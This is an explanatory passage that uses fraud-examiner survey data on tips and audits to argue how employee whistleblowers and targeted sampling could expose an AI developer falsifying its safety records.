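Employees may know about a falsified record without any test. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who defrauded their own employers. According to ACFE's *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), 43% of the 2,402 cases came to light through a tip, and the typical fraud had lasted 12 months. Employees gave 55% of the tips, according to a breakdown in *Unwavering evidence* by whistleblowing.co.za, a company that sells hotlines. It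 also reports that internal audit detected 15% of cases, management review 13% and external audit 2%, while 4% were discovered by accident.

These figures describe a selected group of frauds. For ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each examiner described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Undiscovered frauds are missing. The 2% for external audit also doesn't count frauds that people decided not to commit because they expected an audit.

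Most of these frauds also differ from a developer falsifying its own safety records. An employer that is losing money usually wants to hear the tip, whereas managers who ordered a falsification don't. This strengthens the case for the protected whistleblower channels that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Falsified financial statements are the closest equivalent in the survey, and they appear in only 6% of cases, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. According to the same summary, organisations with surprise audits had a median loss 50% lower than those without. Those organisations probably have other good controls too, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

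A tip can also make sampling far more effective. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test records are false. A random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. If an employee tells the auditor that all ten are among 200 records from one team, a random sample of 50 from those 200 has about a 95% chance. The auditor could then base the finding on the records and leave the employee's name out of the report.
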